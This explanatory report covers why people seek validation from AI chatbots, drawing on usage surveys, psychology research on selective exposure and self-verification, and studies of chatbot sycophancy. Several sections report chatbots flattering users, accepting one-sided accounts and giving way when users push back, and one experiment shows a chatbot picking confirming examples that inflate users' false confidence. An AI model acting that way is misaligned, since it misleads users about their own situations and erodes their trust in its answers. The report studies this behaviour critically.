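# Why people seek validation from AI systems, and what that demand does to the market

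## What counts as seeking validation from a machine?

Validation means telling someone that their view, feeling or action is right or understandable. People seek it from friends, partners, parents and therapists, and in the past few years many have begun to seek it from AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Psychologists studied the wish for agreement for decades before chatbots existed. Chatbots add a source of validation that is available at any hour, costs little or nothing, and comes from a company with a commercial interest in pleasing its users.

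Suppose someone cancels on a friend at the last minute, and the friend is annoyed. That evening the person types the story into a chatbot and asks, "Was I wrong?"

Someone who asks an AI whether they were wrong to cancel on a friend at short notice might want facts, such as how much notice people normally expect or whether one late cancellation usually harms a friendship. They might want a decision, because they can't settle whether to apologise tonight or let it rest. They might just want comfort after an unpleasant evening. They might want agreement that cancelling was fine and the friend is overreacting. Or the episode may have made them doubt that they are a considerate person, and they want to believe it again. They could type the same question in every case, and they may not know which of these they want.

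Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, use a similar list. They distinguish informational support (practical advice and new perspectives), certainty (clarity about what to do next), emotional support (understanding and care) and esteem support (validation and recognition of one's strengths). They asked 228 American adults to describe a personal situation and rate how important each kind of support would be, some with a chatbot in mind and others with someone close to them. Those thinking of a person rated emotional and esteem support much higher, by 0.77 and 0.64 standard deviations. Ratings of informational support did not differ significantly. So when asked in advance, people say they want reassurance from someone close to them much more than from a chatbot, though they may choose differently once they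 have tried both.

### Validation and sycophancy

If the person in the example cancelled because of a fever, "you did nothing wrong" is both validating and true. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, affirm or flatter the user beyond what the facts warrant. Chatbots affirm people considerably more often than other people do. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) divides sycophancy by what the system goes along with. Informational sycophancy concerns facts ("yes, everybody cancels with an hour's notice"), cognitive sycophancy concerns evaluations ("yes, your friend is being unreasonable"), and affective sycophancy concerns feelings ("you have every right to be furious").

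The definition is hard to apply. A human flatterer differs from a sympathetic friend by wanting something. As Du and colleagues point out, a chatbot has no such self-interest, so the test has to lie in the answer itself. But a quarrel between friends can seldom be settled by looking up a fact, and the chatbot has only one side's account. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) therefore counts a confident verdict on a one-sided account as sycophancy, such as agreeing that a user's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them. This seems right for the cancelled evening too. "You were right" can be sycophantic even if the friend would agree on reflection, because the chatbot had no basis for being so sure.

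In this report, a confidant is the person or machine someone takes a private matter to. The demand side is what users want and choose, and the supply side is what companies build and offer.

### Warmth, non-judgment and agreement

People often confuse warmth, non-judgment and agreement, but they explain different choices. Warmth is a matter of tone, non-judgment is the speaker's expectation that the listener will not think worse of them, and agreement is being told that one is right. If someone asks a chatbot whether they were wrong to cancel on a friend, it could warmly tell them they were ("That sounds like a rotten evening, and you probably owe your friend an apology") or tell them they were right without any warmth ("No. Cancelling was reasonable"). A human friend may agree aloud while privately judging the person unreliable.

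Researchers can separate the three, with some effort. Ibrahim and colleagues gave their chatbots identical instructions on tone and varied only how each one responded to the user's views, so a difference between conditions reflects agreement rather than friendliness. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people what they expected from sharing an emotional experience with a human or with an AI. The answers fell into four groups: emotional support, non-judgment, confidentiality and quality of advice. Participants on average expected more emotional support from a human and less judgment from an AI, which suggests that people distinguish between the two. But the emotional-support group includes feeling "heard and validated" alongside empathy and closeness, so a high score could reflect warmth, agreement or both.

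Questionnaires may not be the only cause of the blurring. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot's behaviour. The ratings showed three distinct but correlated components: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. Readers who found a chatbot more sycophantic also tended to find it more empathic. People discussing their own troubles with a chatbot are probably no better than these onlookers at telling a kind answer from an agreeable one.

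### Where ratings come in

Training connects the demand for validation with what developers supply. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. Developers first train a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. They then train it to produce good responses. In one common method, people rate or compare answers, and their judgments are called preference data. Developers train a second model to predict these judgments, then adjust the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly. If raters tend to prefer the answer that says they weren't wrong, the chatbot shifts that way without anyone intending it. For a mathematics problem, developers can instead check the response against a known solution. "Was I wrong?" has no known solution, so developers have to rely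 on a person's or another model's rating of the answer.

### How many people do this?

The main usage figures count personal or emotional use, which is broader than seeking validation, so they are best read as upper bounds. Recent papers often cite three of these figures, two of which have become slightly less precise with repetition.

Shi and colleagues write that around 25% of people report using AI for emotional support. Their source is Stade, Tait and colleagues (2025), in *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health*, who found that 24% of the American adults they surveyed used language models for their mental health, including to learn therapy skills and supplement existing therapy. Stade and colleagues warn that their sample probably has too many technology adopters in it. After adjusting for that, they estimate 13 to 17 million users, or roughly 5 or 6% of American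 adults.

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on a large national panel, reports that 10% of adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Only about half of adults use chatbots at all, so about one user in five turns to them for emotional support or advice. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) breaks the same survey down by age, and that use falls from 20% of adults under 30 to 2% of those 65 and over.

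The 12% figure that Ibrahim and colleagues give for American teenagers is well supported. It comes from *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) and is the share of teenagers who say they have used chatbots for emotional support or advice.

British figures are higher, partly because of whom they survey and which uses they count. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports 31%, but only among people who use chatbots at least weekly, and its question covered help with important decisions as well as talking through relationship problems. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives 33% for any emotional use in the past year.

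The third circulating figure, about 3% of conversations, comes from Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), which classed 2.9% of Claude conversations as "affective". Shi and colleagues call this emotional support, but the category also includes coaching, interpersonal advice and romantic roleplay. Chatterji and colleagues counted single messages to ChatGPT and classed 1.9% as relationships and personal reflection. They contrast this with a much-quoted 2025 ranking by Zao-Sanders that placed therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI. They think that ranking is unrepresentative because it drew on posts from Reddit, Quora and online articles.

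| Source | Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stade and colleagues | US adults, published 2025 | Use of language models for mental health | 24% |
| Pew Research Center | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 US teens aged 13–17, autumn 2025 | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Enock and Margetts | At-least-weekly users among 2,002 UK adults, December 2025 | Personal and emotional support, including decisions | 31% |
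| UK AI Security Institute | 2,028 UK participants | Any emotional purpose in the past year | 33% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 4.5 million Claude conversations | Advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, romantic or sexual roleplay | 2.9% |
| Chatterji and colleagues | About 1 million ChatGPT messages, May 2024 to June 2025 | Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | About 639,000 Claude conversations, March and April 2026 | Asking what one should do in one's own life | 6% |

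The surveys and the company logs are consistent despite their different figures, because the surveys measure the share of people who do something, however rarely, while the logs measure its share of all conversations. Suppose ten people each hold thirty conversations with a chatbot in a month, and three of them bring it a private matter three times each. Personal conversations would then make up nine of the 300, or 3%, even though 30% of the people had them.

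Personal use is also very uneven. In the UK AI Security Institute's survey, 33% had used AI for emotional purposes within the year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Among a hundred respondents, the four daily users would have about 1,460 emotional conversations a year at one a day. The twenty-odd who do it less than weekly would have at most 300 at one a month. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of concentration in over 3 million real conversations, where a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional cues. So most people who confide in a chatbot do it occasionally, but frequent users may well account for most of the confiding conversations.

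Chatterji and colleagues report that 700 million users sent 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025. The 1.9% about relationships and personal reflection still amounts to roughly 340 million messages a week.

### What people ask Claude, and how they press it

Anthropic's 2026 study comes closest to observing the demand for agreement directly. The researchers randomly sampled a million conversations, filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000, and used an automatic classifier to find people asking what they personally should do. About 38,000 qualified. Health and wellness made up 27% of these, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. The person who cancelled on a friend would most likely be counted under relationships, provided they went on from "was I wrong?" to ask "should I apologise?"

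A second classifier measured sycophancy by checking whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly. Overall, 9% of guidance conversations contained sycophantic behaviour, but the rate was 38% for spirituality and 25% for relationships. Because relationship questions are so common, they produced the largest number of sycophantic conversations of any domain, about a third of the total based on the study's percentages. Sometimes Claude agreed outright that the other party was in the wrong, or helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to.

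Users also pushed back by criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of detail from their own side. In one conversation, a person asked whether their texts came across as anxious and clingy, objected to the answer, and got a different one. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without.

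User pushback, which Anthropic gives as one reason relationship advice goes wrong, probably explains less of the problem than it seems to. If pushback had the same effect in relationship conversations as it has overall, the sycophancy rate there would be about 11%, not 25%. For pushback alone to explain the gap, Claude would have to give way in about 85% of the relationship conversations where users objected. More likely, much of the agreement comes before anyone objects, because Claude accepts a one-sided story as told. There is also a measurement problem, because the classifier checks whether Claude holds its position under challenge, which gives conversations with a challenge an extra way to fail.

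These rates describe the Claude models in use in early 2026. The researchers built training scenarios from the ways users pressure Claude, and the next model, Opus 4.7, showed half the sycophancy of Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance. The test was hard because the model had to continue real conversations in which an earlier Claude had already been sycophantic. Other things also changed between the two models, and Anthropic does not claim to know how much the new training data contributed.

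Pushback is also an imperfect sign of wanting validation. Some people who object want the chatbot to agree with them, and others are correcting a misunderstanding. The study relied on an automated grader and on users of Claude, which 6% of American adults use, compared with 44% for ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center. Transcripts also cannot show why someone turned to a chatbot unless the person says so. Some users did give a reason unrelated to agreement, telling Claude that they could not reach or afford a professional.

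## Why do people look for agreement?

Chat transcripts rarely show whether someone wants agreement or a correct answer. Psychologists test this more directly by letting people choose between material that supports their view and material that opposes it. These experiments, which date back to the 1950s, show that people do prefer agreement, though how strongly depends heavily on the circumstances.

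Most explanations of why people look for agreement grew out of Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that conflicting thoughts cause discomfort and that people try to reduce it. In *Cognitive Consistency as a Basic Principle of Social Information Processing*, Gawronski and Strack restate Festinger's definition that two thoughts are dissonant if the opposite of one follows from the other. For example, someone might think "I am a considerate friend" but also know "I cancelled with an hour's notice and upset my friend". A considerate friend would not have done that, so the thoughts clash. The person could give up the flattering belief or look for reasons why cancelling was fine. Festinger expected people who had committed themselves to a view or decision to gather support for it and neglect other information. Psychologists call this selective exposure, and the preference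 for supportive information the congeniality bias.

### What participants chose between

In a typical experiment, participants make a decision (such as whether the defendant in a mock trial is guilty), give an opinion, or report something they do, such as smoking. The experimenter then offers them further reading, usually as a list of titles or short summaries. Half the items support what the participant said and half contradict it, most often two of each. The experimenter counts how many of each kind the participant asks for.

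In an early study from 1961, J. S. Adams asked mothers whether heredity or environment mattered more in a child's development, then let them choose a speech arguing for either side. They overwhelmingly chose the speech that agreed with them. In 1967, Brock and Balloun measured how hard people would work to hear a speech. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) describes how participants heard speeches through static, which they could clear by repeatedly pressing a button. Smokers worked harder to hear a speech denying that smoking causes cancer than one affirming it, and non-smokers did the reverse.

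But when Freedman and Sears reviewed the field in 1965, they found that laboratory experiments contradicted Festinger about as often as they supported him. They thought people mostly encounter information they agree with because that is what surrounds them. Similarly, a person who gets a lot of agreement from a chatbot may not have gone looking for it.

The fullest answer to their doubts comes from Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009). *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* pooled 91 studies covering 300 separate groups and just under 8,000 participants. The average preference for supportive information was d = 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.39), where d measures a difference relative to the ordinary spread between individuals. Hart and colleagues convert d to odds by multiplying it by 1.81, which gives the natural logarithm of the odds. Here that is 0.65, or odds of 1.92 to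 1. At those odds, if 100 people each chose between a supportive and an opposing article, about 66 would take the supportive one, compared with 50 if people had no preference.

The bias is real, but people still choose information from the other side a third of the time. Hart and colleagues found no sign that missing unpublished studies had inflated the average. The evidence is old, with a median publication year of 1981, and university students make up 84% of the groups. High-school students showed the same bias as university students, but the 13 groups made up of other or mixed participants showed a larger one (d = 0.66). For health, personal development and other matters concerning the self, which come closest to what people take to a confidant, the bias matched the overall average (d = 0.36), while for politics it was larger (d = 0.46).

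### When people want the other side

The groups differed much more than chance would explain. Hart and colleagues tried to account for this with a defence motive (the wish to protect one's views and self-image) and an accuracy motive (the wish to be correct). They coded each group for conditions that should strengthen either motive. The table gives their main results, with each d converted into the share of people who would pick the supportive item from a pair.

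| Condition | Groups | d | Supportive picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | 300 | 0.36 | 66% |
| Issue touches personal values | 120 | 0.51 | 72% |
| Issue does not touch personal values | 180 | 0.24 | 61% |
| Closed-minded participants | 6 | 0.69 | 78% |
| Open-minded participants | 6 | 0.11 | 55% |
| Low confidence in own view | 40 | 0.45 | 69% |
| High confidence in own view | 36 | 0.23 | 60% |
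| Supportive material of high quality | 173 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Supportive material of low quality | 23 | 0.00 | 50% |
| View supported just beforehand | 19 | 0.16 | 57% |
| Neither supported nor challenged | 257 | 0.38 | 67% |
| View challenged just beforehand | 24 | 0.27 | 62% |
| Supportive material more useful for the task | 17 | 0.54 | 73% |
| Opposing material more useful for the task | 11 | −0.39 | 33% |

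Surprisingly, confident people are more willing to read opposing views, presumably because they expect to be able to answer them. Commitment, meaning attachment to a view, has the opposite effect. In studies that varied commitment, the preference for information that agreed with them was d = 0.43 among highly committed people and 0.15 among uncommitted ones. The strongest demand for agreement should therefore come from people who badly want to be in the right but aren't sure that they are, which seems to describe many people who ask an AI "was I wrong?"

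The results for source quality also suggest that people look for agreement to defend their views. People clearly favoured agreement when experts had written the material on offer, whereas someone who only wanted the truth would be drawn to an expert who disagreed with them. The bias disappeared when the sources were novices, whose criticism poses little threat and whose support means little. If the same holds for chatbots, people who think a chatbot is competent should value its agreement more and be warier of its disagreement.

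The accuracy motive shows most clearly when opposing information is useful. In experiments such as Lance Canon's in 1964, some participants expected to debate an issue and others to write an essay supporting their own view. Opposing articles were more useful to the debaters, who needed to know what the other side would argue. Across the 11 groups where opposing material had this kind of advantage, the bias reversed, and about two-thirds of choices went against the participant's own view. In the University of Illinois' *Those unsure of own ideas more resistant to views of others*, Albarracín gives the everyday example of people who love a house but still have it inspected before they buy. By the same reasoning, someone who has to face the annoyed friend at breakfast has a good reason to ask a chatbot how the evening looked from the friend's side.

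Hart and colleagues expected people to show less bias toward information they agree with on questions that had real consequences for them, such as smoking and cancer, but found no reduction (0.39, against 0.35 for questions without such consequences). People seem to seek out opposing views when they have a specific use for them, which an important subject doesn't necessarily provide.

Together, the conditions linked to defence explained 13% of the variation between groups, and those linked to accuracy explained a further 7%. Hart and colleagues reasonably conclude that defence is the stronger influence, but four-fifths of the variation remains unexplained, and most of the comparisons are between studies that also differed in other ways. Those other differences can make the comparisons misleading. For example, the bias was larger when participants were anonymous (0.45 against 0.32), which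 seems relevant to private chats, but the gap disappeared once the analysis took the motivational conditions into account.

Another difference from a chat is that participants in the experiments could see from the titles which articles would agree with them. A chatbot user writes a question and gets one reply. They can still influence that reply, for example by leaving out the friend's side of the story, and they can learn from experience which chatbot tends to agree with them. The experiments on selective exposure give a reason to expect both behaviours, but they didn't measure either.

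### Beliefs that feel good

Economists have also studied why people avoid information. The behaviour is puzzling in standard economic theory, where information can help a person decide and can never hurt, because anyone who finds it useless can ignore it. Golman and colleagues count a case as active avoidance only if the person knows the information exists and would decline it even if it were free. In one experiment they review, participants could learn whether they carried two kinds of herpes virus. Five per cent gave up $10 to avoid the result for the milder type, and 16% did so for the sexually transmitted type, which most of them considered more serious. A survey of people at high risk of HIV found that 18% of those who had taken a test never went back for the result. Of these, 23% said they were afraid of it, which is about 4% of everyone tested. Fear of bad news does lead some people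 to avoid information, sometimes even when avoiding it costs them money, but most people in these cases still wanted to know.

Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, explain such behaviour by treating beliefs as goods that people value for their own sake. People enjoy thinking they are capable, healthy or kind. Such beliefs can also be useful, since confidence helps people persevere with long projects and persuade others. People therefore give up some accuracy for beliefs that are pleasant or useful, usually without noticing.

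A simple formula shows how the trade works:

U(b) = f × b − a × (b − p)²

Here p is the probability, on the evidence, that cancelling on the friend was reasonable, and b is the probability the person comes to assign to it. The first term is the pleasure of feeling right, where f is how much the person cares about that feeling. The second is the harm of being mistaken, where a is how much accuracy matters. The error is squared because a slightly rosy view rarely changes what anyone does, but a very rosy one may stop a person from making an apology the friendship needs.

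Suppose the evidence puts p at 0.4, with f = 4 and a = 10. Believing the truth gives a utility of 1.6, all of it from pleasure. Believing 0.6 gives 2.4 in pleasure minus 0.4 for error, or 2.0. At 0.8 the total is 1.6 again, and at complete certainty of being right it falls to 0.4. The best belief is therefore 0.6, or in general p + f/(2a), as long as that is no more than 1. A taste for validation can thus be limited, since this person would be happiest with a mildly flattering answer but better off with the plain truth than with being told they are certainly right.

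The formula greatly simplifies the model in *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005), in which people enjoy looking forward to good outcomes but make worse decisions when their expectations are too optimistic. The paper shows that a little optimism nearly always leaves people better off, because its benefit is first-order and its harm only second-order. The same is true in the example, where moving the belief from 0.40 to 0.41 adds 0.04 in pleasure and subtracts only 0.001 for error. On this view, anyone who cares at all about feeling right benefits from some bias, so a small demand for flattery should be close to universal.

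People can't simply decide to believe something because it would be pleasant. Bénabou and Tirole point out that self-deception must not be too obvious to the person doing it, although a very thin disguise is often enough. A second opinion is a better disguise than one's own excuses because it looks like outside evidence. This may be one advantage a chatbot's agreement has over private rationalising.

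All else equal, the theory predicts that people should want less flattery when more depends on being right. If accuracy matters four times as much in the example, so that a = 40, the best belief drops to 0.45. Brunnermeier and Parker cite experiments in which people judged probabilities more accurately when they had more to lose, but Hart and colleagues found no such pattern for reading choices. The formula can still fit their result, because the best belief depends only on the ratio of f to a. A smoker has more to lose than a non-smoker from being wrong about cancer, but also more to fear from finding out. If both weights double, the best belief stays the same. But f and a are hard to observe, so the theory can be made to fit almost any result after the fact. It needs independent evidence of what people enjoy believing.

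Some of that evidence suggests that people don't seek agreement only because it feels good. In *Miserable But Validated* (Hillman, 2024), participants chose between pairs of news articles, one with bad news that supported their views and the other with good news that went against them. They tended to choose the bad news, even though they expected it to lower their mood. This preference was stronger in people who had learned that the consensus was against them, and in people whom other players had left out of an online ball-tossing game. People may also seek agreement to feel that they belong, or out of self-verification, the wish for others to see them as they see themselves.

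Hillman's result on consensus also seems at odds with the table above, where challenging people just beforehand did not increase the bias. The kind of challenge may matter. Many of the older studies used an argument or a poor test score, and a person can dispute an argument more easily than evidence that hardly anyone agrees with them.

### Confirmation without a motive

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason observed people seeking confirmation for ideas they had no personal stake in. He told participants that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three. A typical participant suspected "increasing even numbers", tried 8-10-12, heard that it fitted, and grew more confident. The actual rule was any increasing numbers. Learning that 8-10-12 fitted told the participant very little, whereas learning that 1-2-3 also fitted would have shown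 that the guess was too narrow.

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha later called this a positive test strategy, meaning that people test an idea by looking at cases where it predicts a yes. This is often sensible. Someone who suspects that a certain food gives them headaches learns more by eating it than by eating something else. The strategy fails when the guess is narrower than the truth, because then every test comes back positive.

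People also word search queries in ways that favour one answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites work by Leung and Urminsky, who found that people often type "caffeine health risks" when "caffeine health effects" would give more balanced results, and don't recognise the query as biased. The question "Is it normal to cancel when you're exhausted?" similarly invites a yes. The person asking may want comfort, or may only be phrasing the question around the first idea that came to mind.

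Hart and colleagues left studies of this sort out of their analysis because a question that fits someone's idea can still be answered no, so their results concern people choosing material they knew would agree with them. The same habit may have contributed to those results too. In an experiment that Golman and colleagues describe, Scherer, Windschitl and Smith asked participants to guess which of two artworks other students would prefer. Some saw the pictures clearly, while others saw only the labels A and B. Participants then chose which comments to read in full, and those who had guessed blind favoured supportive comments just as much as those who had seen the art. The experimenters attributed this to a wish to have guessed right. It could equally be a positive test strategy, since people probably take little pride in a choice between two letters. Habit is a weaker explanation for why the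 bias grows with personal values and commitment, because neither should affect a purely mechanical way of testing ideas.

Batista and Griffiths extended the argument by testing what happens when a chatbot does the confirming. They recruited 557 people online for a version of Wason's task in which the true rule was that all three numbers must be even. Participants saw 2-4-6, typed their guess at the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, then showed them a new set of numbers, and they guessed and rated again. The task ended after three rounds, so each person saw only two new sets. Every set was supposed to obey the true rule, but the experimenters varied how the chatbot chose it.

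| How the chatbot behaved | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Showed random sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Picked sets that contradicted the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Praised the participant, with no instruction about sets | 11.8% | not given |
| Picked sets that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Ran the task with no further instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

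Users of the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as users of the one instructed to confirm. They found the rule a fifth as often as people who saw random even numbers, and they ended up more confident than they began. This large gap in discovery is the solid result. The difference in discovery between the confirming and contradicting sets could be chance, although the difference in confidence is clear. More people dropped out of the random condition (16% gave no final rating, against 2% in the confirming condition), perhaps because it was frustrating. Even if all of them would have failed, the success rate there would still be around 25%.

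Praise alone did not lower discovery of the rule compared with the ordinary chatbot, so the harm in this task seems to come more from the choice of examples than from the compliments. Contradiction also helped less than one might expect. A set such as 2-8-14 rules out "goes up by two" but still fits "even numbers going up", so a participant can move from one narrow guess to the next. Random sets were more likely to rule out several wrong guesses at once. A chatbot that contradicts its users is therefore no substitute for one whose evidence doesn't depend on what they already think.

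Batista and Griffiths also show mathematically that a perfectly rational person would make the same mistake. Suppose someone thinks "even numbers going up by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely. Far fewer sets fit the narrow rule, so a set that fits it is, say, ten times more probable if that rule is true. The person says they suspect the narrow rule, and the chatbot replies with 8-10-12. The odds in favor of the narrow rule go from 1:1 to 10:1, or 91% confidence. After a second example, 20-22-24, they reach 100:1, or 99%. This reasoning would be correct if the examples were drawn at random from sets that fit the true rule. But the chatbot chose them to fit the guess, so they carry no information about whether the guess is true.

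Suppose h is a possible rule, d₀ is the first set of numbers and d₁ is the set the chatbot supplies. If people state each guess with a probability equal to their belief in it, then the average of p(h | d₀, d₁) over all the guesses and the examples they bring back equals p(h | d₀), the belief before the chatbot replied. So each person becomes surer of whatever they happened to say first, but the average belief across many users doesn't move towards the truth. If the examples were drawn from the true process instead, the evidence would increasingly favour the rule closest to the truth.

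People can get agreement from a chatbot without wanting validation. The participants wanted to find the rule and had no attachment to "goes up by two", but the chatbot still gave them confirmation. Batista and Griffiths suggest that it may have treated a stated guess as a request for examples that fit. If the same thing happens in personal conversations, the amount of agreement in chat logs will overstate how much people were looking for. The experiment can't show by how much, because it used a puzzle with nothing at stake and participants didn't choose which chatbot to use.

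### Telling motive from method in a chat

If a person asks whether cancelling was wrong, reads that it was fine, and puts the phone away, either explanation fits. The two explanations predict different behavior when the conversation goes less smoothly, and Bénabou and Tirole's account of how motivated thinking differs from mechanical error suggests which differences to look for.

Unflattering beliefs can help distinguish a habit of looking for confirming evidence from a wish to feel right. People who test ideas by looking for cases that fit should do so whatever the idea is. Someone with this habit who tells a chatbot "I think I was selfish to cancel" would gather evidence of selfishness and become more convinced of it. If they wanted to feel that they had acted rightly, they would welcome a chatbot that disagreed. Bénabou and Tirole think that most people interpret ambiguous feedback about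 themselves in a flattering way, and that people rarely confirm a bad self-image mechanically unless they are clinically depressed. Self-verification complicates this test because some people may want an unflattering view of themselves confirmed.

Reactions to an unwelcome answer are more telling. A person with a poor method but no stake in the result should accept a clear reply that an hour's notice was too little, just as participants in the number task lost confidence when the numbers stopped fitting. A person defending a belief is more likely to get annoyed, argue, or ask again in different words. Anthropic's finding that 21% of users pushed back in relationship conversations may reflect this defensiveness, but to tell, we would need to know how often users also correct mistakes in their favour. Users who only want the chatbot to have its facts straight should object to those too, for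 instance when it assumes they gave a day's notice. If they correct mainly the mistakes that make them look bad, they want more than accuracy.

A developer could test this more directly by having the chatbot end its answer with an offer to set out the friend's side. The user knows about the offer and only has to accept it, so turning it down comes close to active avoidance as Golman and colleagues define it. People who had not thought of the friend's side should mostly accept. Some would decline because they were tired or had already decided to apologise, so the developer would need to compare the results with those for an equally long offer to set out more of the user's own side. If people who expect to see the friend the next day are much more likely to accept the offer to hear the friend's side, that would match the reversal Hart and colleagues found when opposing material was useful.

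Teaching people to ask better questions would also distinguish between the explanations, since it should help a lot if the problem is their method. Bénabou and Tirole cite studies by Dan Kahan and colleagues in which people who scored highest on tests of reflection and numeracy reasoned less self-servingly than others about neutral questions, but more self-servingly about politically charged ones. Skilled questioners might likewise do well on number puzzles but still build a strong case for themselves after a quarrel. Both explanations could also apply to the same person, who might ask a narrow question out of habit, get a yes they weren't seeking, and then argue when a later answer contradicts it.

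## Do people want praise, or to be seen as they see themselves?

Some people who think they are selfish would rather be told they are right than told they are wrong. William Swann, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, has argued since the early 1980s that people seek self-verification (being seen as they see themselves) even when that view is unflattering. The more familiar idea is self-enhancement, the wish to see oneself favourably and be seen that way by others. Most people think fairly well of themselves, so for them the two motives usually lead to the same behaviour.

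### Why defend an unflattering view?

Kwang and Swann (2010), in *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy*, explain that people form views of themselves by watching how others treat them. A child whose parents and teachers keep sighing over lost coats and late homework comes to think, "I'm disorganised." As the evidence builds up, the person becomes surer of the view and starts to rely on it, for instance to predict how a new job will go.

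Swann gives two reasons why people want others to confirm their view of themselves, even a negative one. The first is that confirmation keeps their understanding of themselves coherent. If a colleague insists that someone who thinks they are disorganised is very organised, either the colleague is mistaken or the person has misunderstood much of their own life. The second is that confirmation makes dealings with others more predictable. A colleague who overestimates someone's abilities may ask them to run the annual conference, which they will then do badly.

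Psychologists also study self-assessment, the wish to find out what one is really like. Self-verifiers sincerely believe their view of themselves but look for evidence that supports it, while people seeking self-assessment want the most informative evidence, even if it shows they have been wrong about themselves. After the cancelled evening, someone seeking self-assessment might ask the friend how often this happens compared with other people.

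To separate self-verification from self-enhancement, researchers have to measure what people think of themselves before offering them praise or criticism. Suppose people then rate each kind of feedback from 1 to 7. Those who think they are considerate rate praise 6 and criticism 2, while those who think they are inconsiderate rate praise 5 and criticism 4. Both groups prefer praise, which is self-enhancement, but the first group prefers it by four points and the second by one. Researchers count that difference as self-verification, so they can find it even when nobody prefers criticism.

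### Choosing a critic

Swann, Stein-Seroussi and Giesler (1992) asked participants which of two people they wanted to meet, one who had supposedly evaluated them favourably and one who had supposedly evaluated them unfavourably. Participants talked into a tape recorder as they decided. According to Swann (1997) in *The Trouble with Change*, people with positive self-views preferred the favourable evaluator and people with negative self-views preferred the unfavourable one.

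The recordings suggest that participants with positive self-views chose the favourable evaluator partly because praise is pleasant and partly because it matched what they believed about themselves. The match better explains why those with negative self-views chose the critic, since they didn't enjoy the criticism. In *The self and identity negotiation*, Swann quotes a participant with low self-esteem who thought the favourable evaluator "sounded good" but picked the critic, who seemed to know them better.

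The effect in this experiment was smaller than that summary suggests. Kwang and Swann list it with 81 participants and a correlation of .13 for self-verification. If the two groups were equal in size, that is a gap of about 13 percentage points in the share of people who chose the favourable evaluator. A clean reversal of preferences would produce a much larger gap, and one this size could easily be chance in such a small sample. The replications are better evidence. Swann counts more than a dozen from different laboratories, and the average correlation was .25 across the 19 studies of feedback-seeking that Kwang and Swann accepted as fair tests.

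Swann, Wenzlaff and Tafarodi found in 1992 that people with negative self-views wanted to meet a critic as well as avoid an admirer. Participants could meet an evaluator or take part in a different experiment instead. Those with negative self-views preferred the critic to the other experiment, and the other experiment to the admirer. Fear of disappointing an admirer therefore doesn't fully explain why they chose the critic.

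Self-verification seems to take some thought. Hixon and Swann (1993) describe an experiment in which only participants with attention to spare chose the evaluator who shared their view of themselves. Distracted participants chose the favourable evaluator, even when the praise went beyond what they believed about themselves. People can recognise praise at once, but to doubt it they have to compare it with their view of themselves.

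### Marriages and the fear of rejection

Swann also asked married people to rate themselves and their spouses. According to UT Austin's *Work of Psychologist Featured in Washington Post* (2007), people with high self-esteem felt closer to spouses who rated them well, and people with low self-esteem to spouses who rated them badly. In a 1994 study by Swann, De La Ronde and Hixon, the correlation with closeness among 165 married participants was .30 for self-verification (being seen as they saw themselves) and zero for self-enhancement (being seen favorably). Even people who thought well of themselves felt less close to spouses who rated them extremely highly. Among 179 people who were dating, the correlation was zero for self-verification and .19 for self-enhancement.

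These correlations can't show that seeing each other's faults accurately brings couples together, because couples who are already close may learn more about each other's faults. But they make it harder to dismiss self-verification as something people do only with strangers in a laboratory.

Kwang and Swann attribute the difference between dating and marriage to the risk of rejection. A critical boyfriend or girlfriend may be about to leave, but a husband or wife can usually think their spouse is bad with money and stay married. A 1999 experiment by Rudich and Vallacher fits this account. People with low self-views strongly preferred the favourable evaluator when the unfavourable one seemed likely to reject them.

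The table gives Kwang and Swann's averages for different kinds of reaction. Self-verification draws confident people towards praise and people with low self-views away from it. Adding the self-enhancement and self-verification correlations gives a rough idea of how far a confident person leans towards praise. For someone with a low self-view, self-verification is subtracted from self-enhancement instead. A negative number means a lean towards criticism.

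| Reaction | Studies | Self-enhancement | Self-verification | Confident person | Person with a low self-view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How feedback feels | 25 | .29 | .13 | .42 | .16 |
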